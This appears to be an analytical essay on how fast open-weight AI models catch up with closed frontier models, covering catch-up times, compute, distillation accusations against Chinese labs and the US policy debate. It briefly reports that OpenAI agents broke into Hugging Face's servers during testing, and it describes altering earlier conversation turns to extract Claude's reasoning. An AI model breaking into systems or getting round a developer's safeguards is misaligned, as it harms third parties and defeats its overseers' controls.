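| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

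The 17 months run from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023 to July 2024. The last column shows each catch-up time divided by the average time between releases.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period. Halving fits Opus 4.5 fairly well and GPT-5.2 less well. But three periods are too few to establish a trend, because three unrelated numbers would be in descending order one time in six.

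The halving also depends on the benchmarks, which SemiAnalysis chose after it knew how each period had turned out. By Raschka's count, the original DeepSeek-R1 reached several of o1-preview's score levels after 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, R1 was still 12.1 points short, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025. If catching up took 4.3 months in the reasoning period, it took slightly longer in the agent period, so catch-up times fell once instead of halving twice. The catch-up time for the first period may also be too long. SemiAnalysis tested only a selection of models, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so a weaker open model could have caught up earlier.

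SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, and it put its forecast for the next period behind a paywall. A tidy trend helps sell a forecast, whichever way the trend runs. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, but it is a reason to trust the individual catch-up times more than the trend drawn through them.

The last column of the table helps explain why the lag has persisted. Open models now catch up with a given closed model sooner, but closed labs also release new ones sooner. An open model took about three frontier release intervals to match Opus 4.5, compared with about two in the earlier periods. This doesn't mean that open models have fallen further behind, because each release is probably a smaller step than it used to be.

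### Computing power and users

The leading labs train with far more computing power than most open-weight developers. The table compares Kimi K2.5 with some models whose training computation Epoch AI has estimated. The capability scores come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Released | Training computation, relative to Kimi K2.5 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
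| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.6 times | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 86 times | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 times | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 | 148.2 |

Moonshot reached about the same level as GPT-5 less than six months later with perhaps a tenth of the computing. Epoch AI marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but the difference would still be large even if they were far off. Matching a leading model evidently costs much less than building it first. A follower knows that a goal is achievable and often roughly how to reach it, and it can skip experiments that the leader had to run.

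Computing power therefore seems to matter most for getting to a new level first. It also lets a lab run more experiments and serve more customers. Moonshot couldn't serve any more in July, when it stopped taking new subscribers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing because of American export controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has alleged that Moonshot nonetheless had access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. If so, the deficit may be smaller than it looks.

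Computing power doesn't guarantee a lead. Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 even though its training used an estimated seven times as much computing power. Amazon, which rents out computing power, released a model that was 175 days behind the frontier.

The leading labs also learn from their users. The developer of a coding agent sees what customers ask for and where the model fails. An open-weight developer learns less, because people can run the weights on their own machines, or on a hosting company's, without sending any data back. Some followers appear to want records of how people use coding agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect coding sessions that it could replay through Claude. Nobody has published an estimate of how far ahead user feedback puts the leading labs,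 in months.

### How distillation helps and limits a follower

Followers can also learn from the leader's product itself, through distillation. Copying answers, as DeepSeek's smaller models did with R1's, is only the simplest form. CNAS lists four uses of a stronger "teacher" model:

- It can write new tasks and example solutions.
- It can reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which the "student" then learns to reproduce.
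- It can remove errors and duplicates from existing training data.
- It can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Grading matters more as tasks get longer. A short program can check a sum, but checking that a model has converted a large codebase into another language without breaking anything takes a capable grader. Training on a teacher model's grades also means the student can surpass the teacher, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it.

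All four uses save the follower time and computing power, but the follower can't start until the leader releases the model. If collecting answers and training on them then takes ten weeks, a developer that relies on this method for a skill will be at least ten weeks behind at that skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

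Kratsios made a similar argument in an April White House memo. He wrote that distilled models' abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Followers' dependence on the leading labs may already be weakening for a different reason. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to increasingly use strong open-weight models as teachers, which removes the need for Claude or GPT. A follower could then learn from another follower, although somebody still has to produce the first model at each new level.

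### What the leading labs allege

Distillation is legal and common when the owner of the teacher model allows it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it accuses Chinese developers of gaining access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures it gave in September are much larger.

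| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

In the September report, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. It accuses DeepSeek of doing much the same. If this is true, some people who thought they were trying an open-weight developer's model were actually trying Claude.

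OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a February memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In the same memo, quoted by The News, OpenAI said that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

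American security agencies went further in a joint advisory in September, which called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies also claimed that Moonshot had taken significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's own report provides little support for that claim. It describes campaigns against the older Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Z.ai to copy the model.

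### The replies

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the claim about Fable by writing that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). His dates are debatable, since Raschka gives 9 June as the release date for Fable 5, which would leave about five weeks. That is still very little time to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it is enough to add some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training. Xian also doesn't address Claude models that had been available for longer.

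China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said they lacked evidence, called them a double standard and said that many American companies distil from Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot had published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids the access it complains about.

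Several AI researchers objected that a model's outputs have no copyright, so copying them isn't theft of intellectual property. This legal objection doesn't address whether the copying happened. Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, which is account records and network data. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. But its descriptions are specific enough that inventing them would be a considerable risk with customers and regulators watching.

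### How much does copying matter?

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company benefits from them. For instance, Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. CNAS instead counts tokens, citing Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even divided among three companies, this total exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

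The arithmetic doesn't quite support that. An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data. The shares also weren't equal. DeepSeek made about 1% of the exchanges, or 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens at the same rate, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. The estimate suggests a large transfer to MiniMax and a small one to DeepSeek. For the later Alibaba campaign, the same rate would give at least 1.4 trillion tokens.

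Researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, to measure how much those tokens help. CNAS points out that no outsider has the necessary data and that a full-scale experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers that well-run companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation unless it helped. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but it can't show whether the benefit is two weeks or six months.

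A model's pattern of skills is also weak evidence that it learned from another model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* conjectures that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because it had learned from Claude, whose safeguards left it few examples of advanced attacks. But a model would show the same weakness if its developer had put most of its effort into commercially useful skills, an explanation CNAS gives for similar gaps between American and Chinese models.

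In Anthropic's experiments, copying a frontier model's reasoning helped a student model with dangerous cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. If that holds for Kimi K3, missing cyber examples can explain only part of its weakness at these tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Claude Mythos 5 on some of AISI's simulated networks, although Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5. Moonshot may have learned from other models, but it must have been able to improve its models' cyber skills without copying Mythos 5 directly.

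The Information quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena leaderboards, as saying that Moonshot's K3 challenges the idea that Chinese labs merely distil American models. High scores can't show whether he is right, because both distillation and good research raise them. The most likely explanation is that Moonshot did both.

### Models the public can't see

All public comparisons count from the day a lab releases a model, but the lab may have had it for months by then. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, it took 114 days to release Fable 5.

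Safety problems can lengthen the time between developing a model and releasing it. In August 2026 OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during testing (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra was on the market by late October. Public rankings couldn't include it before its release, even though OpenAI already had it.

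Followers hold models back too, as Meta and Moonshot did before publishing the weights of Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag between finished models is therefore:

private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

People who needed open weights waited up to 148 days for an open model that matched Fable 5. That figure doesn't count the time each company held its model before release. Adding an assumed 114 days for Anthropic and subtracting, say, 30 for Moonshot gives a lag of 232 days, or nearly eight months instead of five. Both holding times are guesses, and if they were equal, the public lag would need no adjustment.

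Longer safety testing at the leading labs would also make open models appear to catch up faster, because it delays the release from which catch-up time is counted. Cloutier and colleagues reject this as an explanation for the short catch-up times of 2026, because GPT-4's delay was longer than Fable's. But they don't give the delays for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the models that Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 caught up with, so their comparison doesn't rule it out.

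### How the leading labs have responded

Anthropic cut its prices in the second half of the year, but it evidently didn't feel forced to match the price of an open-weight model. In July, Fortune listed output prices per million tokens of $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. By December, Anthropic was charging $40 for Fable 5.2 and Moonshot $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Anthropic's price had gone from about 3.3 times Moonshot's to 4 times.

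Older capabilities quickly become cheaper. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold over 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. A lab can charge a high price for a new ability only briefly, which gives it a reason to release models more often. The average time between frontier releases has fallen to 51 days. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would encourage frequent releases even without open models.

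The labs have also made their models harder to copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity. A common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning was to alter earlier parts of a conversation, which new API accounts haven't been able to do since Fable 5.1. Such measures can work, but one lab's defences may just move the copying elsewhere. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber skills, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. Withholding a model altogether, as Anthropic does with Mythos, protects it better but means fewer paying customers.

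Some leading labs also release open-weight models, but not their best ones. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. In Epoch AI's May data, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model released in July, also scores higher than gpt-oss-120b, at 145.8. OpenAI therefore kept its lead while giving developers a useful American option.

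### The American debate over limits

The US government's measures in 2026 mostly target distillation rather than the publication of weights. On 22 April a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish companies that extract American models' abilities without permission. Kratsios's memo followed a day later. In the summer officials threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, and the government considered banning open weights but decided against it.

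Supporters of tougher measures argue that copying spreads. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's capabilities and published the resulting weights, every other developer can distil from them freely. According to ASIS International, Kratsios also claimed in his memo that distillation lets foreign companies remove safeguards and sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

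Much of the American industry disagrees. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. They argued that distillation is an essential technique and that the government should address unlawful extraction with targeted rules, not broad restrictions. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups also urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The companies behind the letter have commercial reasons for their view. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face distributes model weights.

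The two sides are partly arguing about different policies. Stopping fraudulent accounts would slow illicit copying but wouldn't affect published weights. Banning Americans from using Chinese weights would hurt the start-ups but wouldn't stop Moonshot from copying Claude or anyone abroad from downloading Kimi. A ban on publishing weights in the United States would restrict Meta and Amazon, whose models trail the best Chinese ones.

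### Does openness erode the lead?

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure and 133 days behind on the September edition of Epoch AI's index. Both lags are longer than suggested by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote in July that K3 had cut China's lag to "a matter of weeks", down from six to eight months (Shen 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). K3 did rank just behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

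Those releases fit the opposing view, that the leaders keep renewing their lead by using their computing power and revenue to reach a new level while others are still copying the previous one. Better models may also speed up the research that produces their successors, but they can speed up followers' research too. Anthropic reports that Claude was used by Alibaba to help develop Alibaba's own training systems.

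The case for erosion is stronger when it comes to money. A lab that stays four months ahead keeps its technical lead, but it can charge a premium for each new ability for only about four months before a cheaper open model offers something similar. Customers who don't need the latest abilities can leave even sooner, as many on OpenRouter have. But closed models still receive roughly three-quarters of spending there, which suggests that plenty of customers still pay for the newest ones.

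The leading labs also have no guarantee of renewing their technical lead. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI had spent much of the preceding period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter. Open-weight developers had caught up with what closed labs were selling, but not with OpenAI's unreleased research. The gap reopened that September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.
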